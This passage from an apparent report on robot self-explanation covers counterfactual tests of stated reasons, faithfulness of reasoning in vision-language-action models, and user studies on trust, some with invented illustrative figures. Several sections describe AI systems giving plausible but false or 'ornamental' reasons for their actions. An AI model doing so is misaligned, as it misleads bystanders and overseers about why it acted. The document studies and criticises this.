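2. Can the robot carry it out, here and now, with a good chance of success?
3. Does the robot have an obligation, or at least permission, to do so?
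4. Would carrying it out, or failing to, break a norm?

A failed check supplies the reason for the refusal. In one demonstration, someone asks the robot for a mug. The robot's database records that the mug belongs to Ravenna and includes a rule that nobody should use another person's belongings without permission. Handing over the mug counts as using it, so the robot refuses "because it belongs to Ravenna, and I need Ravenna's permission". The software takes both parts of this reason directly from the conditions of the rule.

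Longer chains of reasoning need to be shortened in an explanation. In another example, a robot is holding a knife in its raised hand when a person in front of it tells it to let go. The software infers that the knife could harm the person, and that anything that could harm someone is unsafe. The robot says only that releasing the knife is unsafe, but it can give the earlier steps if asked.

A reason can match the robot's database and still mislead. A robot with wheels instead of legs refuses to do a squat, saying it doesn't know how. Its instructor teaches it the steps, one of which is to crouch down. The robot refuses again, saying it doesn't know how to crouch. This is accurate, but it suggests that another lesson would help, when the robot is physically unable to crouch. Scheutz and colleagues note that the robot would have given this inability as its reason if the database had recorded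 it.

Authority is also a poor guide on a pavement, where almost everyone is a stranger. The woman in the wheelchair has no authority over the delivery robot, but if she asks it to back up, it should usually do so. Scheutz and colleagues also point out that a robot in a supermarket should listen to a stranger who says an aisle is blocked. Their robot is more cautious about safety. It has no rear sensors and refuses to walk backwards, and when told that the area is clear, it replies that it doesn't trust the speaker. A delivery robot with the same rule would need a rear camera before it could do what the woman asks.

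### Testing a reason by removing it

Replaying the moment without the woman in the wheelchair shows whether a robot was really waiting for her. The table compares two robots that both say they were. The first applies a penalty for blocking her. The second ignores her, but an error in its map marks the gap as closed and adds a penalty of 10 for entering it.

| Robot | Replay | Waiting | Reversing | Passing | Choice |
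|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the woman | 4 | 7 | 10 | Waits |
| First | Without her | 4 | 7 | 0 | Passes |
| Second | With the woman | 4 | 7 | 10 | Waits |
| Second | Without her | 4 | 7 | 10 | Waits |

Anyone watching from the pavement would see both robots stop for her and hear the same explanation from each. But the second robot still waits when she is gone, so its stated reason was false.

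The test can miss a true reason when a robot has two sufficient ones. Suppose a man with a pram is following the woman, and blocking him also has a cost of 10, so the total cost of passing is 20. Removing only the woman leaves a cost of 10, so the first robot still waits, even though it did take her into account. The engineer has to remove both people and then put each back alone. Either person is enough to make the robot wait, so "people are coming through" would be a more accurate reason.

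Removing the woman also removes an obstacle, so it can't show whether the robot was responding to a wheelchair user or to any large object. To find out, the engineer could replace her with a wheelie bin of the same size. If the robot waits for the bin too, "something is in the gap" would be a true reason, but "I'm making way for a wheelchair user" would wrongly imply that its software treats wheelchair users differently from other obstacles.

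Some robots also behave differently across replays of the same scene. If a robot waits in 92 out of 100 replays with the woman and 91 out of 100 without her, her presence probably has little effect on whether it waits, but a single replay could easily give the wrong impression.

With a planner, the engineer can delete one entry from the list of detected objects. A neural network that turns camera images into movement may have no such list, so the engineer has to erase the woman from the images.

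### Reasons that only sound right

Learned systems seldom contain reasons that software can look up, so some researchers have trained a second system to supply them. One such technique, called rationalisation, produces a plausible reason after the fact without access to what produced the action. Upol Ehsan and colleagues developed it with the video game *Frogger*. They recorded people explaining their moves aloud as they played, and trained a neural network to translate a game-playing program's moves into similar remarks. This is quick and works however the program chooses its moves. But the network has learned what a person might have said in that position, which may have nothing to do with why the program moved.

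Arnold and colleagues reject this for social robots because people nearby act on the explanations they hear. They require an explanation to be accurate about what caused the action, what purpose it served and which norms guided it. They don't require this of every machine, since a chess program's moves are just as good without an explanation.

They use the example of a flagpole and its shadow. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a remark that usually accompanies an action doesn't explain it. This difference matters when a robot fails. If it drops a cup, its gripper may have slipped, or it may have wrongly believed that someone told it to let go. These faults need different repairs, and only a record of what the robot was attempting can show which one occurred.

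A true reason also helps people predict what a robot will do next. Near Los Angeles, a bystander tried to call the police to a fight by pressing the buttons on a patrol robot. The robot's job was to tell people not to litter, and it kept patrolling. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it could have explained what it was designed to do. If it had claimed to be fetching help, the bystander might have stopped looking for a phone.

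Rationalisations may often be right. Suppose a robot stops near people 100 times a week, 80 times to let them pass and 20 times because it has lost track of its position. A system that always says "I'm letting you pass" would be right 80% of the time. But it would be wrong all 20 times the robot was lost, when a passer-by might have called the operator.

Another approach infers a robot's purposes from a large record of its behaviour. Montese (2026) describes its use on real driving data in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. Researchers list possible desires, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and count how often the vehicle moves from each situation to the next. The vehicle's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will go on to do so. The method can identify unwanted habits, such as ignoring stop signs, even when nobody can inspect the vehicle's software.

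The measure mixes what a vehicle chooses with what it can achieve. Suppose one robot tries to make room in 50% of encounters and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, while another tries in 80% and succeeds in 50%. Both score 0.4 for intention. Montese is therefore adding a second measure, the value that a vehicle would reach if it always chose the right actions. This would be 0.8 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second, so the first could do much more than it does. We can't tell from either number why a robot stopped on a particular occasion, so the removal test is still necessary.

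### Robots that write their reasons

Vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output movements, seem to avoid the problem, because the same network can write the reason and choose the movement. The British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1 in 2023 to comment on driving. It learned from drivers who talked as they drove, but it didn't control the car, so it resembled Ehsan's system. Its successor, LINGO-2, both drives and comments. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes about the causes of a decision before planning the car's path, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it moves.

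Reasoning that a robot writes before a movement doesn't necessarily cause the movement. The network may determine the movement from the camera image and write a suitable sentence alongside. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) therefore distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Learning to write reasons during training might improve a robot's performance even if the reason it has just written doesn't affect its movement.

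According to the same paper, researchers who consider faithfulness usually measure whether the text matches the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) similarly defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome, and proposes checking for it while the robot is running. This check would catch a robot that writes "stop" and drives on, but not the delivery robot with the faulty map, which says it is waiting and does wait.

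### Changing the text and changing the picture

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a more demanding pair of tests. In one, researchers alter the written reasoning and see whether the car's path changes. In the other, they alter an object in the image and have the model write its reasoning and plan its path again. For the delivery robot, erasing the woman from the image could have four results.

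| Written reason | Movement | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Both depended on her, but the text may not control the movement |
| Changes | Stays the same | The text tracked the scene, but she was not why the robot waited |
| Stays the same | Changes | She affected the movement, but the text failed to track her |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Neither depended on her |

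Researchers can also change the text to see whether it controls the movement. In driving models, they have mostly found that it has little effect. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) built a large set of driving questions with written reasoning from nuPlan, a collection of driving data. Removing the reasoning barely changed the models' planning scores, but removing information about the car's own motion and its route cut them sharply. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan.

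*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even clearer test. Researchers kept the scene the same and inserted reasons for emergency braking, for turning and for accelerating hard. The models planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental". If the text had controlled the plan, a reason to brake and a reason to accelerate would have led to different paths.

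This is bad for explanation but not necessarily for safety. A car that always followed its text would be more dangerous to passengers, because it would follow even a mistaken instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about the same robot model, DeepThinkVLA. In an example from *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the model generated a false statement about whether its arm was gripping an object. Researchers corrected the statement and the intention that followed from it, but the arm's next movements hardly changed.

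In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA corrupted instructions in a simulator, which lowered its success rate. They then replaced its reasoning with the text it writes when the instruction is correct, but left the instruction corrupted. In a preregistered test, this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. They conclude that the reasoning text affects the robot's actions, for better or worse depending on whether the text is correct.

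The two results may be compatible. Across forty simulated tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that corrupting the text did the most damage where language alone determined the goal. A robot facing a bowl, a plate and a stove can't see which one its owner wants it to use. It may be able to see whether its gripper is holding something, so it needs the text less for that. The driving models also ignored the inserted reasons when they had images or a record of recent motion.

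Even the 47.8 points don't show that the text usually causes the robot's movements. The replacement text supplied the correct goal when the instruction no longer contained it. With a correct instruction, the robot might not need the text.

If this pattern holds for delivery robots, their written explanations would be least reliable where bystanders most need them. A robot receives a parcel's address only as text, so what it writes about the destination may well guide its movement. But a person coming through a gap is visible to the camera, so the robot may stop for her, or for something else, regardless of what it writes.

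The grip example doesn't show how often a correction fails, and the 47.8 points come from one model in simulation. A result for one model doesn't carry over to another, or to the same model after further training. So a company that wants to present its robot's text as an explanation would need to run both tests on the version it deploys, in situations its robots encounter. *When Reasoning Helps Action* proposes steering a model towards correct reasoning as it writes. That would make the text more accurate about the scene, but the text would be a true reason only if the movement depended on it.

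### Logs, roles and norms

A company can also have other software determine the reason and use the language model only to word it. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in a robot for a retirement home. The robot's software logs each event with its time, the conditions that triggered it, and links to the earlier events that made those conditions true. The conditions come from the program that controls the robot, so they are the actual causes of its behaviour. The links allow an explanation to go further back, but the system gives only the direct causes to keep the explanation short.

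To answer a question, the system identifies the event and uses the question's wording to classify the speaker as a resident, a relative or a technician. It then looks up the event's causes in the log, puts them into stock phrases, and uses a language model to rewrite the result for that kind of listener. The classification was correct 83% to 90% of the time. A wrong classification may produce an unsuitable answer, but the causes in the log are still right.

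The rewriting can alter those causes, though. In one example, Alberto's daughter asks why he had cognitive therapy. The log lists three conditions: the camera had recognised him, he had a session scheduled, and it was the right time for therapy. The final answer leaves out the third. It also begins with the claim that the robot "gave" him therapy, although the log records only an offer, which appears later in the answer. These changes are small, but no step in the process checks the language model's version against the log.

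Gaps in a log can also lead to false answers. When someone asked why the robot was interacting with Pedro, the system found no matching event and prepared to reply that the robot had not seen him. The accurate reply would have been that it had no record of the interaction.

Lloyd and Lewis, in *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, address a question that a robot might have about people: "Why was I sanctioned?" Their software uses abduction, reasoning from a surprising fact to something that would explain it. Earlier abductive software could explain a state of affairs, such as an empty tank, but not why someone performed an action. Lloyd and Lewis add the conditions each action requires, which the software must establish before it can include the action in an explanation.

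Suppose a man kicks the delivery robot. He may have done it because the robot blocked his way when he expected it to yield. That explanation can only be true if the robot was in his way before the kick. If its log shows that it left him 1.2 metres, the explanation fails, and the software has to look for another. Lloyd and Lewis mention misperception and revenge as other causes of sanctions, so he might have misjudged the gap or been angry about a different robot. Several explanations may fit the same log, so the robot should present the one it picks as a guess.

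### Comparing the methods

| Method | Is the reason true? | What it covers | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up plans (Koeman and colleagues) | Yes, if the record is complete | Robots with explicit plans; no why-not questions | Low: records changes as they happen |
| Planning again (Kasenberg and colleagues) | Yes, if the model of the world is right | Simple rules and certain outcomes | High: may need a new plan for each question |
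| Checking instructions (Scheutz and colleagues) | True to the database, which may have gaps | Refusals | Low for immediate effects, high for distant ones |
| Causal log with rewording (Galeas and colleagues) | Yes in the log; nobody checks the wording | Events that the control program logs | Moderate: a small language model on the robot |
| Inference from behaviour (Montese) | True of general habits; uncertain for a single act | Any robot with enough recordings | Mostly in advance, to process the recordings |
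| Rationalisation | Only by luck | Any robot | Low once someone has trained it |
| Written reasoning | Unknown until someone tests it | Any situation the model can describe | Text for every decision, plus repeated tests |

The methods that produce the most reliable reasons work on the fewest robots. A company can partly get around this by using a neural network for perception and steering, and a small planner with explicit penalties for deciding whether to wait or pass. The planner could then supply the true reason the robot waited. Nobody could say exactly why the robot steered a few centimetres to the left on the way there, but bystanders are much less likely to ask about that.

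The arrangement works only if the planner makes the decision. If the neural network can also stop the robot, the log has to record which of them did, or the planner will explain stops it didn't cause. The planner also depends on the network to detect the woman, so the reason it gives should refer to what the robot detected.

At the scaffolding, such a robot could truthfully mention the woman, the width of the gap, the 4 points for delay, the 10 points for blocking her or the state law that requires it to yield. The man behind it, however, may stay only long enough to hear one sentence.

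## Choosing what the robot says and testing whether people understood

The delivery robot may have time for only one sentence, so the people who write its messages have to choose which of its true reasons to give, how much detail to include, when the robot should speak and to whom.

### Which reason to give

The man behind the robot wants to know why it hasn't driven on. He can see the scaffolding but not the woman, so "Someone's coming through" tells him more than "the gap is 1.2 metres wide" would.

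That sentence gives only a cause. "I'm letting someone through first" is almost as short but also names a norm, which makes it a justification. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a 2025 preprint by Malle and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,596 people about robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Justifications did more than explanations without a norm to reduce people's disapproval and restore their trust, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for one act but still trust its decisions in general. A man who thinks the delivery robot should have hurried through may stay annoyed with it, but he also learns that it gives way to people.

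In a sample this large, even a small benefit from a justification can be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show how much the justification helps. If each experiment compared two groups of 600 people, a difference in trust of 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary) would be significant. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is less than a fifth of a point.

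Choosing what the robot says is harder when it refuses an instruction, because it may be both forbidden to do something and unable to do it. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) showed 97 Americans videos of a small humanoid robot standing beside a sleeping person called Gabbie. Someone tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, and the cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations, watched four possible refusals for each, and picked the best.

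| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| The robot might fail | 13 | 4% |

Almost nine in ten of the answers participants chose mentioned the norm, and the contents of the cup and the difficulty of the task made no difference. A robot that says only that it might miss implies that it would throw the coffee if it had better aim. If it says only that throwing would be wrong, people may assume that it can throw. Participants were evenly divided over whether the robot should correct that impression, but the researchers had already told them what it could do. The information would be more useful to strangers on a pavement, who wouldn't know this. The study measured only which answer people preferred, not whether they trusted or understood the robot.

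If the man tells the delivery robot to drive on, it could reply, "There isn't room for both of us." This is true but suggests that the robot would push past the woman if it could. Replying "I'm letting her through, and there isn't room for both of us" avoids that suggestion.

After finding that a robot's own needs, such as energy, did not justify its unwelcome behaviour well, Stange and Kopp (2021) had the robot cite the user's needs instead in *Effects of Referring to Robot vs. User Needs in Self-Explanations*. People generally did not understand the behaviour any better or find the robot more likeable or trustworthy, although the effects varied between behaviours. Having the delivery robot tell the man that it had stopped for his sake might sound considerate, but it would be false and, given these results, would probably gain the company little.

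### How much to say

An earlier study, *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (Stange and Kopp, 2020), compared explanations of different lengths. The robot stated what it was doing, gave a reason for it, or combined the two with "because". Stating the action worked about as well as giving a reason, and the combination worked best.

*Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (2023) gives more detail about that experiment. The 97 participants watched videos of six surprising behaviours. They rated all but the most understandable one as significantly easier to understand when it was explained. Explanations also made three of the four undesirable behaviours more acceptable, but had no significant effect on the acceptability of the desirable ones. A robot should therefore save most of its explanations for behaviour that people find both surprising and unwelcome.

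*REX* (2024) found, in a study of robots that deal with a problem on their own, that detail also helps. People trusted the robot more and were more satisfied when it explained its reasoning than when it only named the type of problem.

But people watching a video for a study have time to listen, and Hanson and colleagues warn that people in a hurry may prefer shorter answers. Here are the delivery robot's options, timed at 2.5 words a second.

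| Message | Time to say it | Distance the man walks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm letting someone through." | 1.6 s | 2 m |
| "I'm waiting because someone's coming through and we won't both fit." | 4.4 s | 6 m |
| The same, plus "Reversing into the driveway would have taken longer, and driving on would have blocked her." | 10.4 s | 15 m |

The second message combines an action with a reason, as in Stange and Kopp's most successful explanations. The robot could give this message first and the rest only if someone asks.

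### When to speak

*Explaining Before or After Acting?* (Stange and Kopp, 2021) found that people liked a robot's unwelcome behaviour less when the robot explained it beforehand than when it did so afterwards. Stange and Kopp had expected the advance explanation to help. It made people feel less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance but treat this last group of results as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence.

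A warning may annoy people when they can't act on it, but on a pavement they often can. If the delivery robot says it is about to reverse, someone behind it can step aside, which matters more than how much she likes the robot.

Robots can sometimes predict their own failures too. LeMasurier, Crandall and Yanco (2024) have a robot keep track of the assumptions a task depends on, so it can explain a problem before the task fails. The delivery robot assumes its route is wide enough. If it learns while still two streets away that scaffolding has closed the pavement, it can tell the customer about the delay immediately.

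A reason that a robot gives during an unwelcome act may take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire, and it refused to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. The robot told half the players "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. All the players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game.

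| Average trust | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |

After the refusal, trust fell by a similar amount in both groups. Players who received the reason then regained nearly all of it, while the others regained about half, and the difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A company that measured trust only immediately after the refusal would have concluded that the reason hardly helped.

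Besides giving a reason, the longer message is politer than the curt "I'm busy" and implies that the robot will come later. A fairer comparison would use a polite message without a reason, such as "I can't come right now, but I'll be there soon."

The longer trust questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game also gives less support than Webb and colleagues suggest. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 points with it, and they point out that only the first fall was significant. But with only 19 people in each group, a difference that small could easily put one result just below the threshold for significance and the other just above it.

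Some robots explain themselves only on request, so they don't have to decide when to explain. When Stange and Kopp tried this in live interactions, participants hesitated to ask for explanations even though the researchers had told them to. A passer-by who has had no such instruction is even less likely to ask. The robot should therefore volunteer a reason when it does something people are likely to find both surprising and unwelcome, and otherwise wait for questions.

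### Who is listening

The same stop calls for different messages to different people.

| Listener | Already knows | Useful message |
|---|---|---|
| Man behind the robot | It has stopped | "I'm waiting because someone's coming through and we won't both fit." |
| Woman in the gap | She is coming through | "I'm waiting for you." |
| Customer | Dinner hasn't arrived | The new arrival time |
| Operator | The robot's route | The detected object, its probability and the three penalties |

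Explanations for different audiences can differ in detail, but they must not contradict each other. If a robot tells the operator that it has lost track of its position, it shouldn't tell pedestrians that it is letting them pass.

Bystanders also hear a spoken message. "I'm waiting for a wheelchair user" would announce the woman's disability to everyone nearby. "Someone's coming through" gives the man all the information he needs, and the robot can record the rest in its log. People who can't hear the message need it in another form, such as text on a phone.

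Stange and Kopp suggest that robots could also adapt to people's preferences over time, for example by varying how much detail they give and whether they speak without being asked. This suits a robot in someone's home. A pavement robot would have to recognise individual passers-by to do it, and few people would want to be recognised just to get a better explanation.

### True reasons that people don't believe

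A true explanation may still fail to convince people. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied "phantom costs", the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. They asked 321 Americans to imagine that a person or a robot offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it, and kept 292 responses. The person or robot explained that it had been eating with friends and had cookies left over. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plausibility of this explanation 5.45 when it came from a person and 2.75 when it came from a robot.

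People who found the reason less plausible trusted whoever gave it less, suspected more bad intentions and were less likely to accept the cookie. Plausibility, the kind of agent and the size of the offer together explained about 28% of the variation in trust. But the researchers measured plausibility and did not vary it separately, so a general suspicion of robots could have lowered both the plausibility and trust ratings.

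The robot's reason was also false, since robots don't eat, and so the study doesn't show what happens when a robot gives an odd but true reason. The robot stuck in front of a puddle might say, "I can't tell whether those leaves are solid." Pedestrians don't have that problem, so they may not believe the robot. The company could briefly explain how the cameras work, but it should not replace the true reason with a more believable one.

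The reasons that restore the most trust are not always the true ones. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external and worst when it attributed the failure to its own lack of integrity. A company that chose messages only by their effect on trust would therefore have an incentive to make its robots blame external causes, even when that was false.

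### Trust without understanding

A better aim is to help people predict what the robot will do and notice when it goes wrong. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson argue in *What Does the Robot Think?* that people inevitably build mental models of the intelligent machines they deal with. A mental model is a person's idea of how a machine works and what it is for, and it may be wrong if the robot explains nothing.

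In an article for the World Economic Forum (2016), Wortham describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues filmed a robot moving around a room and tracking objects, then asked people what they thought it was doing. Most of the viewers were graduates in professional jobs, and almost all used computers every day. They were deceived about the robot, although the researchers had not set out to mislead anyone. A second, very similar group watched the same video beside a live display of each decision in the robot's software and the steps towards its goals. *Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports that such a display substantially improved the understanding of people who knew nothing about the robot.

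People are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-week study of people using an autonomous robot in a healthcare centre. Weekly measurements showed a notable mismatch between how well people thought they understood the robot and how accurate their mental models were. Many studies of explanations, including Stange and Kopp's video study, rely on people's own ratings of how understandable a behaviour is, which may show only that people felt better informed.

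### Three tests of understanding

One direct test asks people to predict what the robot will do. Researchers show a recording of the delivery robot approaching a gap, pause it just before the robot acts, and ask whether it will wait, reverse or drive on. They have to use new scenes, because viewers could answer from memory if the robot had already explained the scene. They also need a balanced mix of actions. If the robot waits in 80% of the scenes, someone who always answers "wait" will score 80% without understanding anything.

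Another test asks what would have changed the robot's action. The researchers can find the right answers by replaying altered versions of the scene.

| Would the robot still have waited if ... | Correct answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| the gap had been 2 metres wide? | No, it would have driven on | There would have been room for both |
| a van had blocked the driveway? | Yes | It wasn't going to use the driveway |
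| a parked bicycle had taken the space where it waited? | No, it would have reversed | Reversing was its next-best option |

People will answer the first question correctly if they have learned that the robot waits when it and a person won't both fit, but not if they have learned only that it waits for people.

In the third test, viewers try to spot the robot's errors. Suppose they watch 20 recordings, and in ten of them the robot does something wrong, such as waiting at an empty gap because its map marks the gap as closed. In an invented result, viewers who hear no explanation identify six of the ten errors and wrongly object to two of the ten correct actions, so they judge 14 recordings correctly. Other viewers hear the robot say "I'm letting someone through" each time, even when nobody is there. They identify only three errors and wrongly object to one correct action, so they judge 12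 correctly. The explanation has made them less critical overall, when it should have helped them tell good behaviour from bad.

### Empty reasons and wrong ones

An empty reason sounds like an explanation but adds no information. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested such reasons by having someone ask to use a photocopier ahead of other people. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed when the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. When the person had 20 pages to copy, 24% agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

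People may react to machines in the same way. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a food recommendation app that gave people real explanations, empty ones or none. People who received empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

A delivery robot that says "I'm waiting because I have to wait" might therefore satisfy people who lose only a few seconds, and a survey of them would make the message look successful. It would probably be less satisfying to someone stuck in the road. The results for "I'm busy" in the firefighting game are consistent with this, because the refusal mattered to the players and they regained only half their trust.

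Stange and Kopp found that stating an action worked about as well as giving a reason. This result is harder to interpret. People who hear "I'm waiting" learn that the robot isn't stuck, but not when it will wait next time. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the behaviour can't show whether they learned when the robot would wait.

Wrong explanations can lower people's opinion of a robot even when it behaves well. Robert Kaufman and colleagues tested this with 232 people in a simulated automated car. Errors in the car's explanations made people less comfortable relying on it and led them to rate its driving as worse, although it drove in exactly the same way.

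If a car says it is slowing for a cyclist and there is no cyclist, it is sensible for a passenger to lose some trust in it until somebody finds out why. Either its software chose the wrong words or it detected something that isn't there, and the passenger can't tell which. The second fault could make the car brake for no reason on a motorway.

But passengers can react to an error only if they notice it. Suppose a car brakes for a plastic bag and says it is slowing for a pedestrian. A passenger who is watching the road may see the mistake and trust the car less. A passenger who is reading may believe the car protected someone and trust it more. The man behind the delivery robot can't check what it says either, because he can't see into the scaffolding. Tests should therefore include errors that people can't check for themselves.

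### Do human-sounding reasons deceive people?

A considerate person would say "I'm letting her through." Someone who hears a robot say this may conclude that the robot cares about the woman, which it doesn't. Critics see this as deception, even if the sentence is factually correct.

Some evidence supports the charge. Some participants in Hanson and colleagues' study preferred refusals that cited a norm because these seemed compassionate, and one praised such a refusal for "showing the most human emotion", although the robot had no emotions.

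Wording can also affect how people assign responsibility. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* first described a robot's actions in terms that implied a mind. People then held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms and clarified their question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. People gave the robot more praise and attributed more intention to it when the consequences were good. Because both changes were made at once, the wording may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a company could benefit if people blamed the robot for its mistakes and forgot who had programmed it.

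One reply is that silence misleads people too. The viewers in Wortham's experiment formed false ideas about a robot that said nothing, though nobody had designed it to deceive them. Technical language isn't a good alternative, because telling the man that "the penalty for passing exceeded the penalty for waiting" would leave him no better informed.

Another reply is that human terms can be accurate if each one stands for something in the software, as "I saw someone" stands for a detected object. The delivery robot shouldn't say "I was worried about her" or claim other feelings, because nothing in its software corresponds to them. This rule still permits most of the useful sentences.

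Accurate words can still lead to false conclusions. If the robot says it saw the woman, she may assume that it will also notice when she raises her hand or calls out, but the robot may have no microphone. Researchers can test for this by asking people what else they think the robot can do. If many wrongly believe that it would stop when someone shouted, the company should change the message or add a microphone.

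A human appearance has mixed effects. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 664 people to imagine being offered a parking space, in half the cases along with an unexplained ten dollars. The offer came from one of five robots or from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The most human-like robot was built to look like him. The unexplained money led people to attribute more of a mind to whoever offered it, and so to suspect hidden motives. People were more suspicious of agents that seemed more alive or more unsettling, but less suspicious of those that seemed more sociable or intentional. A friendly voice might therefore make people less suspicious of a robot without giving them any better reason to trust it.

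This is a problem when it leads to over-trust, which means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. To detect over-trust, a company has to compare people's confidence with how often they are right, because asking them how much they trust its robot won't reveal it.

### Testing a message before using it

A company could test the delivery robot's messages like this:

1. Decide in advance what counts as a pass. Here, a message passes if it raises the accuracy of people's predictions by at least 15 percentage points and leaves their average confidence within 5 points of their accuracy.
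2. Recruit people who resemble those the robot will meet, including wheelchair users, blind and deaf people, and people who don't speak the local language well.
3. Assign them at random to hear no explanation, an empty one or the real one while they watch the robot deal with several gaps.
4. Show them new scenes without any explanation, pause each one before the robot acts, and ask whether it will wait or drive on.
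5. Ask how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%.
6. Ask what would have changed the robot's action, which of its actions were mistakes and what else it can do.
7. Ask about trust last, so that the question doesn't influence the other answers.
8. Repeat the test whenever a software update changes how the robot behaves.

Suppose the company tests the explanation "I'm letting people through" with groups of 100 people, and each person predicts the robot's action in ten scenes. The table shows invented results. It leaves out the group that heard an empty explanation because that group did no better than the one that heard nothing.

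| | No explanation | "I'm letting people through" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 50% | 85% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −5 points | +25 points |
| Trust, out of 10 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

A company that looked only at the last row would adopt the message, but the message fails both parts of the test. Accuracy rose by 5 points instead of 15, and with 1,000 predictions in each group, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 1 point to 9. Confidence rose by 35 points and is now far above accuracy, since people expect to be wrong 15 times in 100 and are wrong 40 times.

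The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each prediction and the result (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone states their group's average confidence. Without an explanation, people guess with 50% confidence, so every difference is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. With the message, the score is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.85², or 0.30, so people who heard it make worse forecasts than those who had no explanation.

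The difference matters when people act on their predictions. Suppose pedestrians step in front of the robot only if they are at least 80% sure that it will wait. Without an explanation, nobody is that sure, so they all hold back until they see what it does, but the message makes everyone at least 80% sure of their prediction. If half of the 1,000 predictions are that the robot will wait, and 40% of those are wrong, people would step in front of a moving robot 200 times. It would usually be able to brake, but people would have been safer without the message.

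The message fails because it describes what the robot is doing but leaves out the condition that determines when it does so. People who hear that the robot lets others through expect it to wait at every gap, but it drives on when there is room for both. The company could try "I wait when we won't both fit", which is just as easy to say and lets people judge from the width of the gap whether the robot will wait.

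Suppose that with this version people predict correctly 78% of the time, are 75% confident on average and rate their trust at 6.5. Accuracy has risen by 23 points, average confidence is 3 points below accuracy, and the Brier score has fallen to 0.17. The company should use the second message, even though people who hear it trust the robot less than those who heard the first.

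## Giving an account after a robot causes harm

Even clear messages won't prevent every accident. Suppose the delivery robot backs into the driveway to let the woman in the wheelchair through and knocks over a man standing there with a white cane. Its rear camera had picked him up, but the software gave only a 0.3 probability that he was a person, and it ignores anything it rates below 0.5.

Several people now want answers, and what they can learn depends on what the company was already recording.

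| Who asks | Question | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The man | Why did it back into me, and could it happen again? | Objects the software detected but ignored, and the 0.5 cut-off |
| An investigator | What happened, and what would have prevented it? | Timed sensor readings, movements and decisions |
| The town | Could the company's other robots do the same? | Which robots use that cut-off, and their near misses |

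If the log listed only the objects that passed the cut-off, it would show an empty driveway. The company could then tell the man in good faith that its robot had detected nobody.

### The ethical black box

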